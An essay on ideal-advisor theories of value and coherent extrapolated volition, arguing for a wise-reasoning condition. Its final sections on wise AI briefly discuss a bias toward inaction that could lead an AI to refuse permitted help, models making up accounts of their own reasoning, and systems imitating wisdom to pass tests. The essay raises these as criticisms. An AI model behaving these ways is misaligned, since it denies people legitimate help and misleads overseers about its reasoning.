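### Which improvements do philosophers ask for?

In 1952, Roderick Firth defined right and wrong by the reactions of an ideal observer. This observer knows every nonmoral fact and can picture them all vividly. He is consistent, has no stake in who benefits, and feels no love or hatred for particular people. Otherwise he is normal. Firth meant his theory to give everyone the same answer, since the observer isn't an improved version of any one person.

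In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt started from an actual person's desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at appropriate moments. He summarized the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995, *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*). Suppose a man turns down promotions because his father despised managers. Brandt would call his dislike irrational if it faded when he pictured what managers actually do, and rational if it lasted. He would also call any other desire that lasted rational, however unpleasant it was.

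Peter Railton proposed an idealized adviser in 1986, in a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007). The adviser, A+, is a person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of the laws of nature, his own body and mind, his circumstances and his history. A+ never makes a mistake in choosing means to his ends. On Railton's account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. A's position matters because A+ knows everything and has no use for an encyclopedia, but A might need one. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains that Railton treats the result as a natural fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

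David Lewis's 1989 symposium paper, *Dispositional theories of value*, defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and his ideal condition was the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A man deciding whether to have children would need to imagine the sleepless nights and the first words as fully as he could, but he wouldn't need to know all of physics.

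In his paper for the same symposium, Michael Smith explains why theories of this kind are attractive. Moral judgments seem to be beliefs, yet people who judge an act to be right are normally moved to do it, and a belief alone doesn't seem able to move anyone. If "right" refers to what we would favor under suitable conditions, a moral judgment can be a belief and still be connected to desire.

These theories require different amounts of knowledge. Brandt requires only established facts, while Railton requires full information, as Murphy (1999) notes in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. They also treat selfishness differently. Firth's observer can't be selfish because he has no stake in the outcome. Brandt, Railton and Lewis leave people's concern for others as it was, unless knowledge or imagination changes it.

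### Can someone know everything and still be the same person?

Some critics doubt that "the same person, but fully informed" describes anyone. Velleman (1988) objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that people's reactions to facts depend on how the facts are presented. A student could learn how farms treat pigs from a table of statistics or from a film, and perhaps only the film would put her off bacon. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't settle which reaction counts as fully informed, because a film of a family enjoying bacon at breakfast can be vivid too.

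Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, focuses more on who receives the information. She calls the improved version of a person an "Ideal Advisor". Norlin (1995) explains her argument with the example of a man who freely points out his friends' faults. His Advisor must be able to feel what the friends feel to understand how much this hurts them, and so may want him to be gentler. But if the man himself lacks that empathy, he may not see why he should listen. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants it.

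In a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Gerald Beaulieu replied to Rosati that people's ideals are part of what motivates them. The blunt man therefore has a reason to listen to a gentler Advisor if he wishes he were gentler, but this reply doesn't help if he is happy as he is.

Rosati also doubts that an Advisor could compare very different lives. Choosing between a life of attention to others and a life of ignoring them changes what a person is able to feel, while choosing a flavor of ice cream leaves the person the same. An Advisor who could fully appreciate both lives might have no settled character on which to base a preference.

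Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, made a related objection. Some lives may be impossible to understand without living them, so suppose the adviser lives each of them in turn. One might be the life of a villager who is content partly because she has never seen a city. If the adviser remembers living in a city, he can't experience her contentment as she does. If he forgets each life after living it and recovers all the memories at the end, he has many verdicts from people with different values and no obvious way to combine them. He might even decide that ordinary people's lives are so much worse than his own that they would be better off dead.

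Several replies lower the standard that the adviser has to meet. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information, and that a theory could instead rely on what people would want if they knew as much as they were capable of knowing. Gwern argues in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel's case depends on the adviser never making a mistake, which no moral theory can guarantee. One commenter there suggests that if a person's informed selves disagree about which of two lives is better, neither is better for that person.

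Loeb's main worries are more practical. Learning enough about even a few possible lives could take lifetimes. We could limit the adviser to the science of his own day, but then what is good for people would depend implausibly on when they lived.

These problems seem less serious if idealization only estimates what is good for people and doesn't define it, because an estimate can be useful without being perfect. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posted as crazy88, interprets coherent extrapolated volition this way when it is applied to one person. The article also suggests that a version in which a person's possible selves form a kind of parliament might escape Sobel's objections.

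Yudkowsky, commenting on the article, also denies that living a life is always the best way to judge it. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather have the lives he might lead judged by his current values. This avoids the problem of the addict, but any flaws in his current values could then affect the judgment.

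### Why idealize at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why we should idealize a person's desires at all. As Sobel recounts in a 2009 article, Enoch compares idealizing a person to charging a watch's battery. We charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks the time better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make the reading wrong. Similarly, if people's desires determine what is good for them, it's unclear why ignorance should disqualify any of those desires. But if knowledge helps people detect what is already good for them, their desires don't determine it.

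*Ideal Decisions*, a 2005 blog post, asks whether something is good for me because my idealized self would choose it, or whether my idealized self would choose it because it is good for me. The post compares this to Socrates' question to Euthyphro about whether the gods love what is good because it is good.

Sobel replies with the example of a careful taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have her rinse her mouth between flavors and vary the order. These precautions help ensure that she reacts to the ice cream and not to her toothpaste. Taking them doesn't assume that some flavor is her favorite regardless of how she reacts. In the same way, information ensures that people's desires respond to what an option is actually like. Enoch is not persuaded, and answers in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

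The taste test seems a good reason to give people more knowledge and imagination. But a taster's rinsing her mouth isn't supposed to change which flavors she likes, and Sobel's argument gives no reason to make anyone kinder. An idealization based on this argument will make people kinder only if better information happens to do so.

### The argument from psychology

Psychologists' findings about intelligence, reasoning and schooling raise a different objection to idealizing people by knowledge and speed alone:

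1. An idealization that adds only knowledge and speed relies on these to improve people's values.
2. Among actual people, they improve values only weakly or unreliably.
3. Actual people are a reasonable guide to what would happen to idealized people.
4. Therefore, a further condition is needed.

### Does idealization have to improve anyone's values?

A theory of one person's good may not aim at moral improvement. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind such theories, that we should use a person's own ends to judge how well her life goes. It might be good for a miser to keep his money even if he ought to give it away. The argument doesn't apply to a theory that is only about what is good for a person.

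But philosophers also use these theories to explain morality, and for that they have to add concern for others. Firth and Railton both added it as a requirement rather than relying on knowledge to make people unselfish. Firth made his observer impartial. Railton defined moral rightness in terms of what is good for each person and required that everyone's interests count equally.

The objection is a bigger problem for Brandt. He argued that people whose desires had survived cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that they would choose it mainly because they were already benevolent. Knowing exactly which policies would help the poor would help a kind man support them, but it would also help a spiteful man block them.

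Yudkowsky's comment on the article about Ideal Advisors describes a procedure with the same limitation. An AI would separate what a person ultimately values from what he believes, then replace his beliefs with its own more accurate ones. If he is about to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it's water, the AI can work out that he would rather have water. This is an excellent way to correct mistakes about means, but by design it doesn't change his ultimate values. If one of them is revenge, better beliefs will help him get it. So the first premise holds for any idealization that is meant to produce moral values but gives people only more knowledge and faster thought.

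### Are knowledge and ability really such weak influences?

Much of the evidence supports the second premise. More intelligent people are no more agreeable than others, numerate people favor their own political side about as much as everyone else does, and ethics professors generally behave no better than their colleagues. But more intelligent people express less racism, and students bought less meat after studying the ethics of eating it, so "unreliably" is a better description than "weakly".

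Knowledge should help most when a bad attitude rests on a false belief. A landlord who rejects foreign tenants because he thinks they don't pay their rent may change his mind when he sees records showing that they do. One who simply dislikes foreigners can accept the same records and still reject foreign tenants. The correlation between intelligence and prejudice doesn't show how many prejudiced people are like the first landlord. If most of them are, full information could improve attitudes much more than the correlation suggests.

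### Can we generalize from people to idealized people?

The third premise is the most doubtful, because the differences between people are tiny compared with the changes philosophers imagine, and a weak influence can have a large effect if the change is big enough.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters. Suppose that intelligence causes all of its correlation with each trait, and that the relationship stays linear far beyond the human range. Suppose also that an average person's intelligence rises by ten standard deviations, or 150 IQ points.

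| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Change in standard deviations | Result for an average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | −0.19 | −1.9 | Less prejudiced than about 97% of people |
| Agreeableness | 0.00 (at most 0.02) | 0 (at most 0.2) | More agreeable than 50% to 58% of people |

On these assumptions, a change this large would give reason to expect less prejudice but not more kindness, since a correlation of about zero multiplied by ten is still about zero. Both assumptions are also generous. Part of the correlation with prejudice probably comes from family background, and part may reflect which groups researchers asked about.

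The relation between intelligence and values might also stop being linear at levels far above ours. Someone who had only seen water get hotter between 20 and 90 degrees wouldn't predict that it boils. A mind far more intelligent than ours might understand something about other people's suffering that changed what it cared about. But its values could also change for the worse, and evidence about people can't show which is more likely, so we would need some other reason to expect an improvement.

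Under Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, the harder it would be to explain an idealized wish to the person as he is now, the less weight the wish has as an instruction. It loses less weight as a warning. If our distant idealized selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we couldn't understand, he thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it. This rule limits the damage if faster thought makes our values worse, but it would also hold back any moral improvement that we couldn't yet understand.

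Schooling is also a poor stand-in for full information. An extra year at school teaches a teenager a small selection of facts, some of which may be false, while Railton's A+ has complete and vivid knowledge. No school can fully teach a landlord what it's like for a family to be turned away because of their accent.

If Rosati is right that an Advisor must empathize with people to understand how they feel, learning how the family felt would make the landlord more sympathetic. That would support the case for knowledge, but only because informing him had also changed his character. According to Gwern, Anton Tupa argues in a 2006 thesis that someone could assess a life perfectly without taking the viewpoint of the person living it. If so, the landlord could know exactly how the family felt and not care, just as torturers have some idea of what hurts their victims and hurt them anyway.

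One could also reply that people differ in their starting values, so intelligence could make everyone kinder without producing a correlation between intelligence and kindness. But this would require people who became more intelligent to start out less kind, by just enough to cancel the benefit. There is no obvious reason to expect this.

People who point out differences in starting values also face a problem. If a person's values after idealization depend heavily on the values he began with, more knowledge and faster thought aren't the main causes of the result. We would then need to know whether the starting values were good enough, or change how we idealize people whose values weren't.

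### Doesn't coherent extrapolated volition already go further?

Supporters of coherent extrapolated volition can point out that it already includes more than knowledge and speed, because it is based on what we would want if we were also "more the people we wished we were". This answers the charge that the proposal relies on knowledge alone, but supporters who make this reply are agreeing that a further condition is needed.

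Whether the clause is the right condition depends on what people wish to be. It works well for Fred, who hates Steve but hopes to hate nobody. But under it, a man who admires ruthlessness and is ashamed of his soft heart would become more ruthless. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, asks what people would want if they knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control or more ability to change themselves. Self-control has the same problem, because it would help the other man resist his pity just as it would help Fred resist his hatred.

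One ruthless man would have little influence, because the AI acts only where people's idealized wishes broadly agree. But Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also wants blocking an action to be easier than bringing one about. A determined minority would therefore struggle to start a persecution, but it might be able to prevent the AI from helping people the minority despised if most others only vaguely favored helping.

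Anyone who proposes a stronger condition has to answer Enoch's question about why we should idealize in that way. If we make the idealized person kind because we are already sure that kindness is good, we can't treat his approval of kindness as independent evidence that kindness is good. Sobel's taste test suggests that we could justify a condition without assuming the answer by showing that people who don't meet it misjudge their options. For example, a man who is furious with his brother may read every word of his brother's offer to make peace and still take it for an insult.

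## Could wise reasoning be written into the conditions of idealized reflection?

A man who mistakes his brother's peace offer for an insult may know all the facts and still judge them badly. We could therefore require an idealized person to reason wisely as well as to know more and think faster. Perspectival metacognition, the half of the common wisdom model that concerns thinking, is a natural candidate for this requirement because it describes how to reason and mostly leaves the conclusions open.

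### Wisdom in place of full information

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius has developed the main account of this kind. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her 2008 book *The Reflective Life* explains how to choose what to value, but not what to choose. She calls this a "process" account, as opposed to a "target" account. The four virtues she defends are perspective, attentional flexibility, optimism and self-awareness. Perspective includes not letting small injuries to oneself hide the great suffering of others.

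In *Wisdom revisited*, Tiberius and Swartwood (2011) start with ordinary people's idea of wisdom, as psychologists have recorded it, and revise it in light of philosophical requirements and research on how people think. Their method is a form of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our general principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

Tiberius (2012), in *Constructivism and Wise Judgment*, argues that good reasons for action are the ones a person reaches by judging wisely, which means overcoming biases, being humble and open-minded, empathizing with others and reflecting at the right times. She points out that when people describe good judgment, they have in mind someone who cares about others and knows a lot about some important topics, unlike Firth's ideal observer, who knows everything and has no stake in anything. She thinks wisdom must consist largely of strategies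 for coping with how little we can know.

This helps with Rosati's question of why anyone should listen to an improved version of themselves. If we improve a person's judgment only in ways they already regard as improvements, they have a reason to care about the result. But they may have no wish to reflect on their life at all. Tiberius replies that the desire to live reflectively isn't arbitrary, because it is part of being a reflective person, but this does little to address people who aren't reflective.

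### Would someone who knew everything need to be wise?

Humility is a strange thing to require of a person who knows everything. But knowledge and speed might not solve every problem that calls for wisdom. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that people need wisdom for intractable problems, which they can't solve by analysis alone. A problem can be intractable for several reasons:

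- We can't list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities.
- Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results.
- The situation keeps changing, or is unlike anything we have met before.
- The calculation would take too long.
- The values at stake can't be put on one scale.
- The choice would change what we want.

Complete knowledge and unlimited speed could remove the first four difficulties, but they wouldn't clearly remove the last two, which concern values. A woman deciding whether to have a child might know exactly how she would feel as a mother and without children. She would still have to decide which future self's feelings should guide her. So even an idealized person with all the facts might need wisdom, and one with only some of the facts would need it more.

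### What would the condition require?

In a 2025 preprint of their article, Johnson and colleagues define six metacognitive processes, including deferring to experts when appropriate. We can turn them into five requirements, each with a way to tell whether a person has met it.

| What the idealized person must do | How we could tell |
|---|---|
| Find the limits of his knowledge and defer to those who know more | His confidence matches how often he is right, and he can name a belief that would change his decision if it were false |
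| Consider other people's standpoints | They accept his description of what they think and why |
| Fit his judgment to the context | His verdict changes when we change a relevant detail, and stays the same when we change an irrelevant one |
| Weigh conflicting interests | He names everyone who stands to lose and gives a reason for each loss he accepts |
| Allow for change | He describes several ways events could go and says what would make him reconsider |

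These tests are stricter than a questionnaire. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, for example, people rated how useful it would be to "carefully examine whether one's view of the situation may be wrong". Someone could give this the top rating and never do it. The study reports that scores on the scale it used, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, correlate at only 0.48 over two years. So it would be safer to apply the condition to each piece of reasoning than to judge a person wise and trust whatever they conclude.

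All five requirements concern the process of reasoning rather than its conclusions. If an idealized person who meets them rejects revenge, we learn something about where careful reasoning leads, at least from his starting point. We would learn nothing new from his rejection if not wanting revenge were itself a requirement.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because we need some values to decide which details are relevant and what counts as a reason for accepting a loss. Tiberius accepts this. Humility, for instance, lies between arrogance and having no confidence, and we can't find the right point without judging how people should think. A programmer therefore couldn't write the condition in purely factual terms.

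### Idealizing a man with a grudge

Suppose Peter hasn't spoken to his brother Tom for nine years. Tom borrowed $20,000 from him to open a restaurant, the restaurant failed, and Tom never mentioned the money again. Peter believes Tom spent most of it on a car. Tom has now written to ask if they can meet, and has offered to repay $200 a month. Peter wants to reply that he would rather lose the money than see him.

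We first idealize Peter by giving him only more facts and faster thinking. He learns that Tom did spend the money on the restaurant, stayed away because he was ashamed, and can't afford more than $200 a month. If Peter was angry mainly about the car, his grudge may disappear. But he may resent the nine years of silence more than losing the money. If so, he can now build a better case against Tom, because he thinks faster and knows exactly how many times Tom could have called and didn't. He also knows that Tom was ashamed, but nothing makes him give this any weight.

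Once we add the condition, Peter has to check whether he is reading the letter fairly, perhaps by asking how he would read it if a friend's brother had written it. He has to describe the nine years in a way that Tom would accept, which means admitting that he told the whole family Tom was a thief. He has to consider their children, who have never met, and the possibility that Tom has changed since he was 26. He might still resent the silence but agree to meet.

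The condition won't always change the result:

- *The grudge rests on a mistake.* If Peter cares only about the car, the facts are enough.
- *The grudge is justified.* If Tom has sent the same letter to three other people he owes money and repaid none of them, both versions of Peter may refuse to see him.
- *Peter values revenge.* He might understand Tom perfectly, consider everyone's interests and conclude that a brother who behaves like this deserves to suffer.

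The evidence only modestly supports expecting a change in the remaining cases. Self-distancing has made people's reasoning about their own conflicts somewhat wiser, but researchers have little evidence that the conflicts then go better. An idealized Peter would also reason far more carefully than the people in those experiments, so we have to guess how far the results apply to him.

### Could a person reason wisely toward bad ends?

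The vengeful Peter is a problem because he meets the condition. Philosophers disagree about whether he could be wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) contrasts Aristotle, who thought nobody could be practically wise without being good, with Dennis Whitcomb, who argues that even a deeply evil person could be wise. It sides against Whitcomb on the grounds that wisdom is among the highest human virtues. But this is partly a dispute about the word "wise", and if the condition covers only how people think, Peter meets it whether or not we call him wise.

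Tiberius replies, more convincingly, that good reasoning limits the values people can end up with. Many bad values depend on bias, closed-mindedness or ignoring facts, and wouldn't survive without them. She thinks eating pigs is wrong, for example, and suggests that people who disagree are biased, overlook relevant information or misjudge what matters. But this is hard to establish, since a thoughtful pig farmer could accuse her of the same errors.

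She grants that wise people who start with different values might never agree. She thinks this doesn't undermine anyone's reasons from their own standpoint, because Peter, for example, has no grounds for rejecting what he would conclude by his own standards of good judgment. That may be enough for a theory of what Peter has reason to do, but it is less reassuring for coherent extrapolated volition, which would combine Peter's wishes with everyone else's, including Tom's.

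Johnson and colleagues suggest that concern for the common good may often be the best policy even for selfish people, because they have to deal with the same partners again or protect their reputations. But as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this reason disappears once someone no longer needs other people's cooperation.

### Should the condition include moral aims?

We could exclude the vengeful Peter by also requiring moral aspirations, the other half of the common wisdom model. The objection is that we would then be assuming the values we were supposed to discover through idealization.

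How serious this is depends on the aim. Pursuing the truth assumes very little, since anyone who idealizes people by giving them facts already thinks truth matters. Balancing interests assumes that other people count for something, but leaves open how much. An orientation toward shared humanity is more contentious, because some people would put their family or their God first, and others would include animals.

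Tiberius's account isn't neutral either. It requires empathy and makes helping others decide well one of the wise person's basic goals. She defends this by arguing that it belongs to the ideal of wisdom people already have, but this doesn't show that the ideal is correct.

We could limit the problem by idealizing each person twice, once with the moral aims and once without. If both versions of Peter would agree to meet Tom, his decision doesn't depend on the values we added. If only the version with moral aims would agree, we are relying on those values and have to defend them directly.

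### Does the condition favor compromise, or one culture?

People score higher on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale if they tried "to find a solution that works for both sides." But suppose Tom had stolen the $20,000 and now offered to return half if Peter apologized for calling him a thief. Peter would be right to refuse, and a condition of idealized reflection that required compromise would make his judgment worse.

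The requirement to weigh interests avoids this, because Peter can meet it by explaining why Tom has no claim to the other half. In a similar example from Johnson and colleagues, Willa tells her quarreling children to compromise over money, but she would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. But a rater may find it easier to give credit for a compromise than to recognize a justified refusal. Humility also needs a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a beginner isn't wise just for admitting to knowing no philosophy, and that wise people need some confidence in their own judgment to advise others.

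The requirements may also reflect the cultures of the people who wrote them. This is awkward for Tiberius, who starts from ordinary ideas of wisdom and says that a standard has authority only for people who can recognize it as good judgment. A man whose community admires silence after an insult might not recognize a standard based on talking things through as good judgment.

Some of the requirements seem to apply across cultures. According to the encyclopedia, the Confucian *Analects* and the *Daodejing* both connect wisdom with knowing one's own ignorance. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* found that answers to the scale's questions were consistent with one another among both Chinese and American participants, with reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.93. But this doesn't show that the questions mean the same thing in both countries. It would help to judge what people have understood rather than how they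 express it, since Peter can understand Tom's side well enough to describe it without ever discussing it with him.

### Building wise machines

Johnson and colleagues want to make AI systems wise, and their plan raises many of the same issues. They distinguish two kinds of strategy. Object-level strategies produce possible answers to a problem, and include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal calculation. Metacognitive strategies are for managing the others, which includes finding the information they require, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking that the result makes sense. A leading cardiologist, for example, needs metacognition to see that she should ask a junior colleague who knows the patient better instead of trusting her own judgment.

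They argue that AI systems are weaker at metacognition, since language models often misjudge the strength of their evidence and invent answers when they should admit ignorance. The studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that we should align AI with a fixed set of values. People disagree about values, and today's values may be wrong, as many past ones were. An AI built around today's values could hold back moral progress. They would rather align AI with the right strategies for reasoning, and rely on institutions such as governments and markets to help people and AI systems keep revising their values. One strategy they suggest is a bias toward inaction, in which an AI doesn't act if the action would be harmful under any of several conflicting human norms.

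This avoids choosing a final list of values, but someone still has to decide which strategies are right. A bias toward inaction isn't neutral, because failing to act can also do harm. If one influential norm condemned educating girls, an AI following this strategy might refuse to help a girl learn to read.

Johnson and colleagues hope that wise AI would also care about the common good, because wise reasoners tend to be more cooperative. Their evidence includes the public goods experiments, in which the effects were modest. They leave open whether people could use wise AI for malicious purposes, and whether greater wisdom would make this more or less likely.

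One proposed test of whether an AI is wise would start with the social dilemmas that psychologists give to people. Researchers would write new, detailed versions, because the originals may be in a model's training data. Human experts or other models would then score the reasoning as well as the answer. Some dilemmas would be about the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out a request that might be unethical.

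Training a model to reason wisely is harder because developers usually reward it for its output, which a judge may approve of for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest first training a model to recognize when a situation calls for humility, then training it to act humbly. Alternatively, developers could ask the model for both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only if both are right. But Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models make up explanations of their own reasoning, so rewarding the right explanation might produce better explanations without changing how the model reaches its answers.

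### Can a machine or a person fake it?

Someone can learn to imitate any standard we can measure. Swartwood, who worked with Tiberius on her account of wisdom, argues that psychologists' scales may detect some things that practical wisdom requires, but don't measure practical wisdom itself. If so, an AI could get a perfect score on the scales and still lack practical wisdom.

Language models already sound wise in some respects. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models were cautious and often began by saying that moral dilemmas have no universally accepted solution. This may be a polite manner that developers trained into them, which a rater could mistake for intellectual humility. The models also recognized famous dilemmas, so they may have been repeating well-known summaries.

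Other tests cover parts of wise reasoning or abilities close to it. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six models averaged 81% on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people. But a con man could also do well on a test of what other people feel. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) evaluates the humility of AI agents faced with conflicting information separately from their accuracy. An agent might give the right answer without noticing that its sources disagreed.

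*CLASH* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models can consider other standpoints, by having them judge high-stakes dilemmas from several perspectives. Models that reason at length before answering did consistently better than similar models that don't, which suggests that more thinking helped them understand people's values. But models had trouble recognizing when a person would be torn, and none did well on both clear-cut and ambivalent decisions. Human accuracy was about 93%. A system with this weakness might record that Peter firmly wants revenge when he is torn about it.

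Changing the details of a case is a better test than looking for humble phrases. A good judge should become less willing to recommend a meeting if we rewrite Tom's letter so that he blames Peter for everything, but should give the same advice if we change only the color of the paper. A system that has only learned to sound balanced may recommend a meeting every time. It could also learn to pass such tests, and if it gave good advice in every situation, we might not care whether it was imitating wisdom. But idealization would take the system far beyond situations where we could check its advice.
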